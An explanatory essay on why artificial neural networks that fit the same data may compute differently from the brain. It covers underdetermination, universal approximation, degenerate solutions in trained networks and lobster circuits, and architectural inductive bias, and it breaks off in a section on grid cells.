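# Why artificial neural networks that fit the same data can work differently from the human brain, and what measured brain wiring adds

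## What does it mean for a network to match a brain?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. The idea came from neuroscience. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and their framework became the basis for much of today's AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Neuroscientists now use artificial networks to model behaviour and brain activity, a practice that Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) call neuroconnectionism in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*.

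Some of these models predict quite well what a person will answer, or how a patch of cortex will respond, but that doesn't mean they reach the answer the way the brain does. Whether they do depends partly on what "match" means, and the word has several meanings.

### A network small enough to follow

Suppose a network classifies photographs by whether they show a cat. For each photograph, it receives only two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how pointed the ears are and one for how visible the whiskers are. (A real network would start from the pixels.) Two units, which form a hidden layer, sit between these inputs and a final unit that outputs a score. A score above 0.5 counts as "cat".

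Each unit in the hidden and output layers multiplies each incoming number by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. It then adds a constant called the bias, which is zero throughout this example, and applies an activation function, which here passes the sum on if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. In Network A, the first hidden unit has a weight of 1 from the ears and 0 from the whiskers, the second has the reverse, and the output unit has a weight of 1 from each hidden unit. A photograph with ears at 0.6 and whiskers at 0.2 therefore produces 0.6 and 0.2 in the hidden layer and a score of 0.8.

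A network's architecture is its units, the connections between them and the operation each unit performs. Network A is a feedforward network, meaning that signals run only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, as brains do. The weights, which are not part of the architecture, are free parameters, meaning numbers that nobody has measured and that training or the modeller must set. Network A has six weights, while ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, has over 23 million parameters, as Doerig and colleagues note.

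Training needs an objective, which measures how wrong the network is, and a learning rule, which changes the weights to reduce that error. The objective might be the squared difference between the network's score and the correct one. If the correct score for a cat is 1, Network A's 0.8 gives an error of 0.04. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019) explains the usual learning rule, gradient descent, which calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In the example, the rule raises the weight from the ear unit by three times as much as the weight from the whisker unit, because the ear unit was three times as active. Backpropagation calculates these effects efficiently for all the layers of a deep network, working backwards from the output. Given enough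 hidden units, a network of this general kind can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy.

Real neurons are far more complicated than the units in an artificial network. According to Quanta Magazine, a deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

### What the measurements capture

A researcher who wants to model a brain needs data from one. The most accessible data are behavioural, such as whether a person says "cat" when shown a photograph. Such data contain no direct information about any single neuron, but an experimenter can learn more from behaviour by interfering with the brain that produces it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes an example from the fruit fly. Cowley and colleagues silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in each male, then tracked six features of the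 males' movement and song in 459 courting pairs. Their network had one unit per type, and they set a type's unit to zero when training on flies with that type silenced. They used no neural recordings in training, yet the network reached a 35% correlation with the responses of real neurons, which is well above zero but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Electrodes pick up the electrical impulses, or spikes, by which neurons signal. They can sample 10,000 times a second or more, and they can separate individual neurons, but only those close to the probe. In humans they require surgery. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. One study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite used high-density probes and isolated 596 in total across eight neurosurgical patients, up to about 100 at a time, in recordings that typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

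Calcium imaging records many more cells, but with less precise timing. Researchers engineer neurons to produce a protein that lights up when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires. A microscope can then follow up to about a million individual neurons at once in the mouse cortex, though at that scale it takes only about one image per second. One widely used protein also takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to lose half of it, so closely spaced spikes blur together. The method cannot currently be used in living human brains because of ethical limits and the need for genetic engineering.

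Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, across the whole human brain and without surgery. A typical study divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres across, and even a one-millimetre cube combines signals from tens of thousands of neurons. The signal takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so when someone listens to speech, more than 20 words can influence a single brain image.

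No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A model fitted to neural recordings is therefore fitted to a sample of the brain's activity, and in humans that sample is very small or very blurred.

Researchers build the model in three main ways. They can train a network on a task, such as labelling photographs, and compare it with brain data only afterwards. This is a task-optimised network, the kind that *Contravariance Theory* (2026) aims to explain. They can also adjust a network until its units reproduce recorded neural activity, then study it as a stand-in for the circuit. Or they can start from a connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which. They then allow the model only those connections and fit the parameters that the map does not supply.

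### Same answer, same activity, same mechanism

Two systems match in their outputs if they give the same answers to the same photographs. Alan Turing's test requires this kind of match. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that matching outputs is not enough for a model of the brain, because very different internal processes can produce identical behaviour.

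The cat network shows how easily this happens. Network B has the same architecture as Network A, but all four weights into its hidden layer are 1 and both weights into its output unit are one half. For the photograph with ears at 0.6 and whiskers at 0.2, both of its hidden units produce 0.8, and its score is 0.8. Both networks also give 0.8 for a second photograph, with ears at 0.2 and whiskers at 0.6. They agree on every other photograph too, so an observer who saw only the scores could not tell them apart. But the hidden units respond to these two photographs with different patterns in Network A and with the same pattern in Network B.

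A representation is the pattern of activity that an input evokes in a layer of a network or in a brain area. To compare representations, researchers show the same photographs to a network and to a person or an animal, and record the responses of the network's units and of the neurons or fMRI voxels. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?*, a neuroscience blog essay, describes the two classic procedures. One fits a linear mapping from the model's responses to the brain's and scores how well it predicts them. This score is the model's neural predictivity. The other, representational similarity analysis, tests whether photographs that evoke similar patterns in the network also evoke similar patterns in the brain. Neither requires a unit in the model to correspond to a particular neuron. Feather and colleagues propose that a score is high enough when the model differs from a brain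 by no more than one brain differs from another.

Networks with identical outputs can differ internally much more than Networks A and B do. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out mathematically every way a two-layer network without nonlinear activation functions can solve a given task. Their example task linked items to places in a hierarchy. They could choose weights that kept the answers correct while making the hidden-layer patterns for the items trace the outline of an elephant, a shape unrelated to the hierarchy. This freedom has limits, and it shrinks considerably if the network must also tolerate random disturbances to its weights.

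The same analysis shows that matching representations do not guarantee matching outputs either. Changing Network A's output weights to 1 and 0 makes it judge by the ears alone, although its hidden layer does not change. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) says that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, but it uses a stricter definition, under which two representations are similar only if they agree on what is needed to reconstruct the input. Two such representations are equally useful for any task computed from that input. Whether each network uses them for the same task still depends on the later connections.

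The last thing to compare is the mechanism, meaning the causal steps by which one state of the system produces the next and finally the answer. Network C has the same weights into the hidden layer as Network B, but its output unit gives a weight of 1 to the first hidden unit and 0 to the second. B and C have the same hidden activity and the same score for every photograph, so they are identical in any comparison of representations. If we silence the second hidden unit, Network B's score for the photograph above drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and it no longer classifies the photograph as a cat. Network C's score stays at 0.8, because its second hidden unit was active but did not contribute to the score.

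Similar failures occur in more realistic models. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that keep a running total of a signal. One was a line attractor, in which activity stays wherever the input last pushed it. The other was a chain, in which the signal passes from one pattern of activity to the next and is lost at the end. They fitted a standard model to recordings of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both were line attractors, which was wrong for the chain. Each scored above 6 on a measure where earlier work had taken anything above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. The mismatch probably arose because a model with only a few internal dimensions cannot contain a long chain, and can hold a memory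 only by making some of its activity sustain itself.

Seeing only 5% of the neurons caused that error, but knowing more of the internal state doesn't guarantee a correct model. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron that obeys the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of the nerve impulse. Those equations contain hidden variables for the opening and closing of gates in the cell's membrane. With the voltage held at set values, they could read the fastest of these variables out of a trained model almost perfectly, explaining over 99% of its variance. Yet the model's rate of change for that variable agreed poorly with the true equations. The voltage setting alone already explained 97.6% of the variance, so the model's internal state added little to the score.

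An intervention separates Network B from Network C, and Qian and colleagues likewise regard direct perturbation of neural activity as the main way to check a proposed mechanism. The xcorr essay calls for a score that tests whether a virtual lesion in a network predicts what a real lesion does to a brain, and notes that no such score existed when the essay was published. Cowley and colleagues' experiments, which silenced neurons in flies, are a step towards one.

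### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction between simulation and emulation, which many people use interchangeably. Their definitions follow Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the target's internal processes. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

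Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. Similarly, a system that merely simulates a person's judgements about cats could agree with that person on every photograph tested so far and disagree on the next one.

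A match has to be defined at a chosen level because nobody proposes to copy everything in the brain. The companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum for a brain emulation: approximately all the neurons, an accurate map of their synapses, a variety of cell types, units that are at least simple spiking neurons, and a time scale fine enough for spikes. It treats accuracy as a separate measurement, so a model can meet the minimum and still be inaccurate. Doerig and colleagues look for a more abstract level that keeps the essential mechanisms and leaves out details that cognition does not need. They doubt that a molecule-by-molecule model would explain cognition any better than one brain explains another. A model can therefore share the brain's mechanism at one level of description and differ from it at a finer one, so anyone who claims that a model "works like the brain"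 has to say which level they mean.

These definitions cover what an emulation is, but not how to recognise one from the available data. Researchers have only answers to a limited set of questions and recordings from a fraction of the neurons. When is a good fit to such data enough to conclude that a model works as the brain does?

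## Why can many different networks fit the same data?

Usually a great many networks can fit the same data well, so a good fit alone does not reveal the mechanism. The three cat networks, which have identical scores, are a small example.

### What a flexible network can fit

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function as closely as desired, provided it has enough hidden units. Their main result covered units whose activation function rises from 0 to 1. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that all activation functions except polynomials work, apart from some very irregular ones that their theorem doesn't cover.

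In symbols, let g be any continuous function of the inputs, K any closed and bounded region of inputs, and ε any margin of error above zero. Then there is some number k of hidden units, with suitable weights and biases, for which

|g(x) − [β₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + βₖ·σ(wₖ·x + bₖ)]| < ε for every x in K.

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is the activation function, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit j, and βⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. A polynomial σ fails because adding units can't raise the degree of the output. If σ squares its input, for example, any weighted sum of such units is at most quadratic. The activation function in the cat networks, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), is not a polynomial, so the theorem applies to it. The biases also matter, because without them the output of a layer of ReLU units with one input can bend only where that input is zero.

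Hornik and colleagues also proved that n hidden units are enough to reproduce any n data points exactly. This is easy to see when the inputs lie on a line and each unit switches from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The first unit is on for all the data points, and its output weight equals the first target. The second switches on between the first and second points and adds the difference between their targets, and each later unit does the same for the next point. This works for any targets, so a network with 100 hidden units can reproduce a neuron's responses to 100 photographs just as well after someone has shuffled the responses. A perfect fit to the data used in fitting is therefore very weak evidence about what produced those data, which is why modellers test on data they held back.

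The theorem establishes that at least one suitable network exists, but not that there is only one. It also does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, and Leshno and colleagues note that their paper "does not concern learning". Hornik and colleagues blamed failures in practice on inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine, and they left open how many units a given accuracy requires. The guarantee holds only within the region K, and it concerns approximating a function that is already defined throughout K, whereas an experimenter knows the brain's responses only at the inputs tested.

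### Different functions, or the same function computed differently

Underdetermination is the situation in which the available data are compatible with more than one model. Suppose an experimenter presents stimuli of strength 0, 1, 2 and 3 and records responses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Here are two small networks that fit:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 3)

The second unit in g stays at zero until x passes 3, so both networks reproduce all four responses exactly. At x = 5, f gives 5 and g gives 5 − 2·2 = 1, because the response of f keeps growing while that of g peaks and then falls. Any weight c in place of the −2 would fit the data equally well and give 5 + 2c at x = 5, so the four measurements put no limit on the prediction there.

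Networks that fit the same data can also differ within the tested range. The function ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2) is zero except between 1 and 2, where it forms a small bump. Adding it to f changes the response at 1.5 from 1.5 to 2 but doesn't change the response at any of the four data points. How a trained network responds between and beyond its data points depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some of the solutions that fit rather than others.

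The second example is a network without activation functions, whose output is y = W₂·W₁·x. W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. If we replace W₁ with A·W₁ and W₂ with W₂·A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the output becomes W₂·A⁻¹·A·W₁·x. A⁻¹ and A cancel, so the output is the same as before for every x.

Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which copies the inputs into the hidden layer, and let W₂ = (1, 1). For x = (1, 2), the hidden activity is (1, 2) and the output is 3. Applying A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] changes the hidden activity to (3, 2) and the output weights to (1, 0), but the output is still 3. Both networks add their two inputs, but the original adds them at the output, while the altered one adds them in its first hidden unit and gives the second hidden unit no weight. As with Networks B and C, silencing the first hidden unit would expose the difference.

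More stimuli would eventually separate f from g, because they are different functions, but the two linear networks would give the same answer to every stimulus. A model that has learned the wrong function will fail on new inputs, whereas one with the right function and the wrong internals could predict behaviour correctly on every new input and still be wrong about the effects of a lesion.

Even a complete recording of a network's activity may not be enough to recover its connections. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied a simple kind of recurrent network in which four quantities calculated from the weights determine all the activity and output, while six others affect only how the network learns. They built two networks that shared the first four but differed in some of the other six. The networks had identical activity and output, and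 adding noise to the input did not distinguish them. Once both began training on a task, their outputs diverged, and one network's error reached a plateau while the other's did not.

### How much freedom the hidden layer has

Braun and colleagues, who arranged hidden activity in the shape of an elephant, extended the method using the matrix A to cover every solution of a two-layer linear network. They divided the input directions into three sets. The first set matters for the task. The second varies in the training data but doesn't matter for the task, and the hidden layer can carry it as long as the output weights cancel its effect. The training data never vary along the third set, so they don't constrain the weights for those directions, and networks can disagree about new inputs that vary along them, much as f and g disagree beyond x = 3.

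They then asked which additional requirements would force the hidden layer to reflect the task, and found that tolerance of noise in the weights constrains the hidden patterns. Good performance on a second set of data does not force the hidden layer to reflect the task. Tolerance of noisy inputs determines what the network computes along directions the data never covered, but leaves the hidden patterns almost as free as before. When the noise in the weights is suitably scaled, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared output weights. For the input (1, 2), that sum is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 in the original linear network above and 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 14 in the altered one. The networks that minimize this sum across all the training data differ only by rotations and reflections of their hidden activity, which leave the similarities between patterns unchanged.

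The argument may apply to brains, whose synapses are noisy. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) accept that a universal approximator could in principle solve a task by any algorithm, but point out that trained networks often resemble neural data anyway. They suggest that a few biological facts, such as that firing uses energy and that firing rates cannot be negative, rule out most of the alternative algorithms. They describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated", particularly in vision, where the brain's algorithm is unknown.

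Activation functions reduce this freedom, since a ReLU between A and A⁻¹ usually stops them from cancelling. But many changes to a ReLU network still leave its output the same for every input. One can reorder the hidden units, double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units with no outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

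This freedom makes a high similarity score hard to interpret. In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. The score depended mainly on whether the hidden layers carried information that the task did not need, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. A network with a rich, loosely constrained hidden layer predicted others well even when it solved a different problem.

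### What training finds in practice

The alternatives above were built deliberately, but ordinary training also produces different solutions to the same task. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 copies of a recurrent network with two neurons and four weights, each from random starting weights, to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) by time 10. All the networks were near the target at time 10, but their solutions differed qualitatively. Some settled near the target, some cycled past it repeatedly, and some passed through it once and then faded to zero.

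They also trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after waiting as long as the gap between the first two. One solution timed both intervals with the same sequence of internal states, in effect counting down from the longest gap in training and restarting the count at the second pulse. Another used separate states for the two intervals. Both worked for the trained gaps of 20 to 50 time steps. When the second pulse came later than that, the countdown network reached the end of its count and responded before the pulse arrived, while the other network's activity cycled. The 400 networks fell into only a handful of types.

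*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of what widens or narrows the range of solutions. Degeneracy means that structurally different networks or circuits produce the same activity or behaviour. The researchers trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped each one soon after its error fell below a fixed threshold.

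They measured how much the 50 networks differed at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials used in training, or of the delay in the comparison task, and calculated how much the networks' errors varied. For internal dynamics, they estimated a rule for each network that predicts its next state from its earlier ones, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. For weights, they paired up the networks' units to match as closely as possible, then compared the connections. They then varied four factors.

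| Change | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More hidden units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simple connections | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes the hidden units instead of relying on their initial random responses. The result for larger networks depends on holding feature learning constant, because adding units alone tends to weaken it, which can make the dynamics more varied.

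Networks trained on harder tasks therefore had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Their dynamics and behaviour fit Cao and Yamins's proposal that difficult tasks leave fewer workable solutions, but their weights do not. But in the row for feature learning, networks with more similar dynamics on the training task behaved less consistently on longer trials, which Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting. Because the distances have no natural scale, the study shows whether each factor made the networks more or less similar, but not how close they came to a single solution.

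Even 50 training runs can miss solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be predicted from the activity of earlier networks. On classic neuroscience tasks, ordinarily trained networks store information in stable or slowly changing states. The penalised networks stored it in constantly changing patterns, and some outperformed the ordinary networks under difficult conditions outside the training range.

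Some features recur across training runs. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms, from 4 to 50 cycles per second. In every network, a largely separate population of neurons produced the slowest rhythm. But the networks varied in how they switched between a given pair of rhythms. A network might bring in different neurons, shift its average activity, or change the relative timing of neurons so that their oscillations cancelled or reinforced each other. Analysing only one network could not have shown which findings were general.

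### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Biological circuits also appear able to produce the same activity with different settings. In the lobster, a circuit of about a dozen neurons near the stomach produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Researchers know how these neurons connect. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of the neurons and synapses must be set to produce the rhythm.

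They simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five versions each of two neurons and six of the third, all with electrical behaviour seen in real cells. Each synapse could take one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron. The combinations gave 20,250,000 circuits, and simulating them all took several months on a computer cluster.

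Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced bursts in the right order. In 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, also fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. These circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered the full range of strengths. Prinz and colleagues picked three circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. Even within these groups, most synapses ranged from absent to very strong.

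The seventh synapse, from the second group of neurons in the firing order to the third, was an exception. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although the simulations tried values up to 100. Matching the rhythm therefore narrowed down the strength of this synapse fairly well but barely constrained the strengths of the others. The seventh synapse is weak in real animals too.

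Simulations can show which circuits would work, but not which ones lobsters have. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of models are suitable for judging how much real circuits vary. The models also left out two cell types, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemical signals that modify the rhythm in a living animal. But they also cite measurements showing that the density of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals. A separate modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found similar variability. All the circuits in one of its databases fired in the same order with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the permitted range.

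### A range of brains

If different circuits can do the same job, two brains may do it by somewhat different mechanisms. Prinz and colleagues predicted that a circuit's output would vary less between animals than some of the properties that produce it. Extrapolating from a dozen lobster neurons to the human cortex is a large step, and their simulations cannot show how much people vary. But the human brain has far more parameters that could compensate for one another, and it would be surprising if evolution and experience had set them identically in everyone.

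Braun and colleagues cite evidence from several species that the neural activity associated with a stimulus also drifts over time within a single brain. Their simulations show how this could happen without any change in behaviour. As a network moved among equally good solutions, its output stayed the same, but a decoder trained on its initial activity quickly stopped working.

Researchers often average across individuals to reduce experimental noise, but this is risky when the individuals really differ. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in the linear network that adds its two inputs produces a second network that also adds them, because the sign changes in its two layers cancel. But averaging the two networks' weights gives zero for every weight, so the averaged network always outputs zero. Similarly, a table of average synapse strengths could describe a circuit that no animal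 has and that would not work.

The target for a model of the brain is therefore a range, and Feather and colleagues propose judging a model's distance from a brain against the distance between brains. Huang and colleagues suggest also comparing populations, so that a collection of trained networks would vary in the way a group of animals does. A mismatch between one network and one person is then weaker evidence against the network than it first appears. The range still has limits, since almost 98% of the lobster circuits failed the stricter test. Those circuits also varied only within a single wiring plan, with the same three kinds of neuron and connections drawn from the same seven, and a typical artificial network starts from a very different plan.

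## Why would a different architecture lead to a different solution?

The difference in wiring plans is a further reason to expect a brain and an artificial network to reach different solutions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The data leave many solutions open.
2. Which of these a learner tends to reach depends on its inductive bias.
3. Architecture is part of that bias.
4. Brains and artificial networks differ in architecture.
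5. They will therefore probably reach different solutions, and the difference will show on inputs unlike the training data.

The functions f and g, which agree at four points and diverge beyond them, illustrate the first step. The second step is nearly true by definition. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, imagine a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", so the guess depends on the learner. Researchers can test whether architecture affects such guesses by training different architectures on the same data.

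### Two rules for forming a question

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, so that "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. In a sentence this simple, moving the first auxiliary gives the same result. But for "The dogs that don't bark do bite", the main-clause rule gives "Do the dogs that don't bark bite?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Don't the dogs that bark do bite?" The researchers left every question where the two rules give different results out of the training set. After training, the first word of a network's answer to such a statement showed which rule it was following.

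The networks processed sentences one word at a time, updating a hidden state after each word. The researchers tried a simple recurrent unit and two more elaborate ones, the GRU and the LSTM, which have gates that control what the network retains. They combined each unit with no attention, location-based attention or content-based attention. Attention lets a network draw on its hidden states for all the input words as it produces each output word. Only content-based attention checks what those states contain when selecting among them. The table shows how often the answers began with the main clause's auxiliary, as a median over 100 networks of each design.

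| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Every design except the one that failed got between 77% and 100% of sentences of the familiar kinds exactly right. On the new kind, the designs ranged from almost always using the first auxiliary to mostly using the main clause's auxiliary.

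McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to whether a network limits the size of the numbers in its memory, which has no obvious connection with grammar. A GRU keeps every number in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM has an extra memory with no such limit. A network can use a number that grows without limit to count words, and counting makes it easier to find the first auxiliary. Adding a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention raised its share of main-clause answers from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its share from 78% to 54%.

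They also built networks whose connections followed each sentence's grammatical tree. These networks gave the main-clause answer 99% of the time with correct trees and 5% of the time with incorrect ones. An ordinary GRU that received the correct tree as brackets in the text gave that answer only 35% of the time, so the information helped much more when it was part of the network's structure.

A second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present, tested whether any of these networks had a general preference for grammatical structure. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the new verb should agree with "zebra" ("swims"), but a network could make it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks" ("swim"). Only the tree-based networks usually chose the subject (94%). The GRU that had done well on questions scored 0%, so its earlier success did not come from a general bias towards grammatical structure.

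An architecture's bias therefore depends on the task. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), both a nesting rule and a counting rule fitted the training data, and this time every LSTM leaned towards nesting, the more hierarchical rule. Among transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, 24.4% learned the counting rule perfectly. The LSTMs had about 250,000 parameters and the transformers at most 153,000, so size may explain some of the difference.

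### The same architecture with a different seed

Individual networks varied widely around the medians in the table. Among simple recurrent networks with content-based attention, individual networks gave the main-clause answer from 17% to 90% of the time. These networks differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the training examples.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports a similarly wide spread among 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, that were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentence pair, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

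Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, help to separate the effects of architecture and seed. They trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks coping with the longer numbers and others not. Networks with a single layer always failed on the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they added numbers of familiar length perfectly. Highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers.

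In that experiment, architecture determined which outcomes were possible and how likely each was, and the random seed determined which one a particular network reached. So a disagreement between one network and one person is weak evidence about architecture unless it is larger than the disagreements among networks of the same design.

Direct evidence also supports the claim that differences appear mainly on unfamiliar inputs. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compares language models of 124 million parameters that differ only in how many of their attention components use a particular mathematical function. The models started with the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. The choice of function made little difference on text like the training data, but a large and uneven difference on other kinds of text.

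### How brains differ from artificial networks

Brains differ from typical artificial networks in many ways, and each could favour different solutions.

| Feature of brains | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Recurrence and feedback | A circuit can apply the same step repeatedly, and later stages can influence earlier ones. A feedforward network has a fixed number of steps. |
| Sparse wiring | Most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, so signals must take indirect routes, and some computations become harder. |
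| Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells | An artificial unit can raise the activity of one target and lower that of another. Most neurons do one or the other, so a circuit may need extra cells to compare signals. |
| Many cell types | Cells that respond at different speeds could track events on several time scales without having to learn to do so. |
| Spikes and timing | The order of spikes, or their coincidence, can carry information that a single activity level per unit leaves out. |
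| Local learning rules | If synapses rely mainly on signals available nearby, and not on the final error as backpropagation does, the same wiring could settle on a different solution. |
| A body | An animal's actions determine what it senses next, so its experience differs from a fixed set of examples. |

Learning rules and bodies also influence which solution a learner reaches, although they are not strictly part of the architecture. The proposed effects of several of these features are plausible inferences, not experimental results.

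There is better evidence that loops and sparse wiring affect what a network can compute. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained all 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on each of the 65,536 functions that turn four binary inputs into a yes or no. Most wirings could compute only a few of these functions exactly. Wirings with loops of two or three neurons did better, and for many functions, removing any connection from such a wiring left it unable to compute the function. Larger networks could learn a much wider range of functions after the researchers added a few sparsely connected interneurons, modelled on brain cells that link other neurons. But switching between two common activation functions had no significant effect on learning, so some design differences may be unimportant.

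Talpir and Schneidman trained each network on every possible input, so their results show what a given wiring can compute but not which solution it would learn from incomplete data. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) examines learning from incomplete data in tasks that require tracking a changing state. It argues that recurrent networks, unlike transformers, are biased towards learning one update that they can reuse at every step. This would help explain why transformers often fail on sequences longer than those in training.

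The argument implies that brains and artificial networks will reach different solutions, but nobody can yet predict from a list of their differences where those solutions will diverge or which one a brain would favour. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), most measures of complexity are too coarse to distinguish the biases of different architectures, and matching an architecture to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

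### Eleven thousand networks and the grid cell

Navigation offers a rare chance to compare the solutions of trained networks with one that neuroscientists know in some detail. Animals can keep track of their position by adding up their own movements, which is called path integration. In mammals, this relies on grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells belong to several groups, or modules, each with its own lattice. Lesions and genetic changes that disrupt grid cells impair path integration, as Dorrell and Whittington (2026) describe in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

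Several groups have reported that artificial networks develop grid-like units when trained on path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) state in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that recurrent networks do so if their activity cannot be negative. If the task and one simple constraint were enough to produce grid-like units, differences in architecture might matter little.

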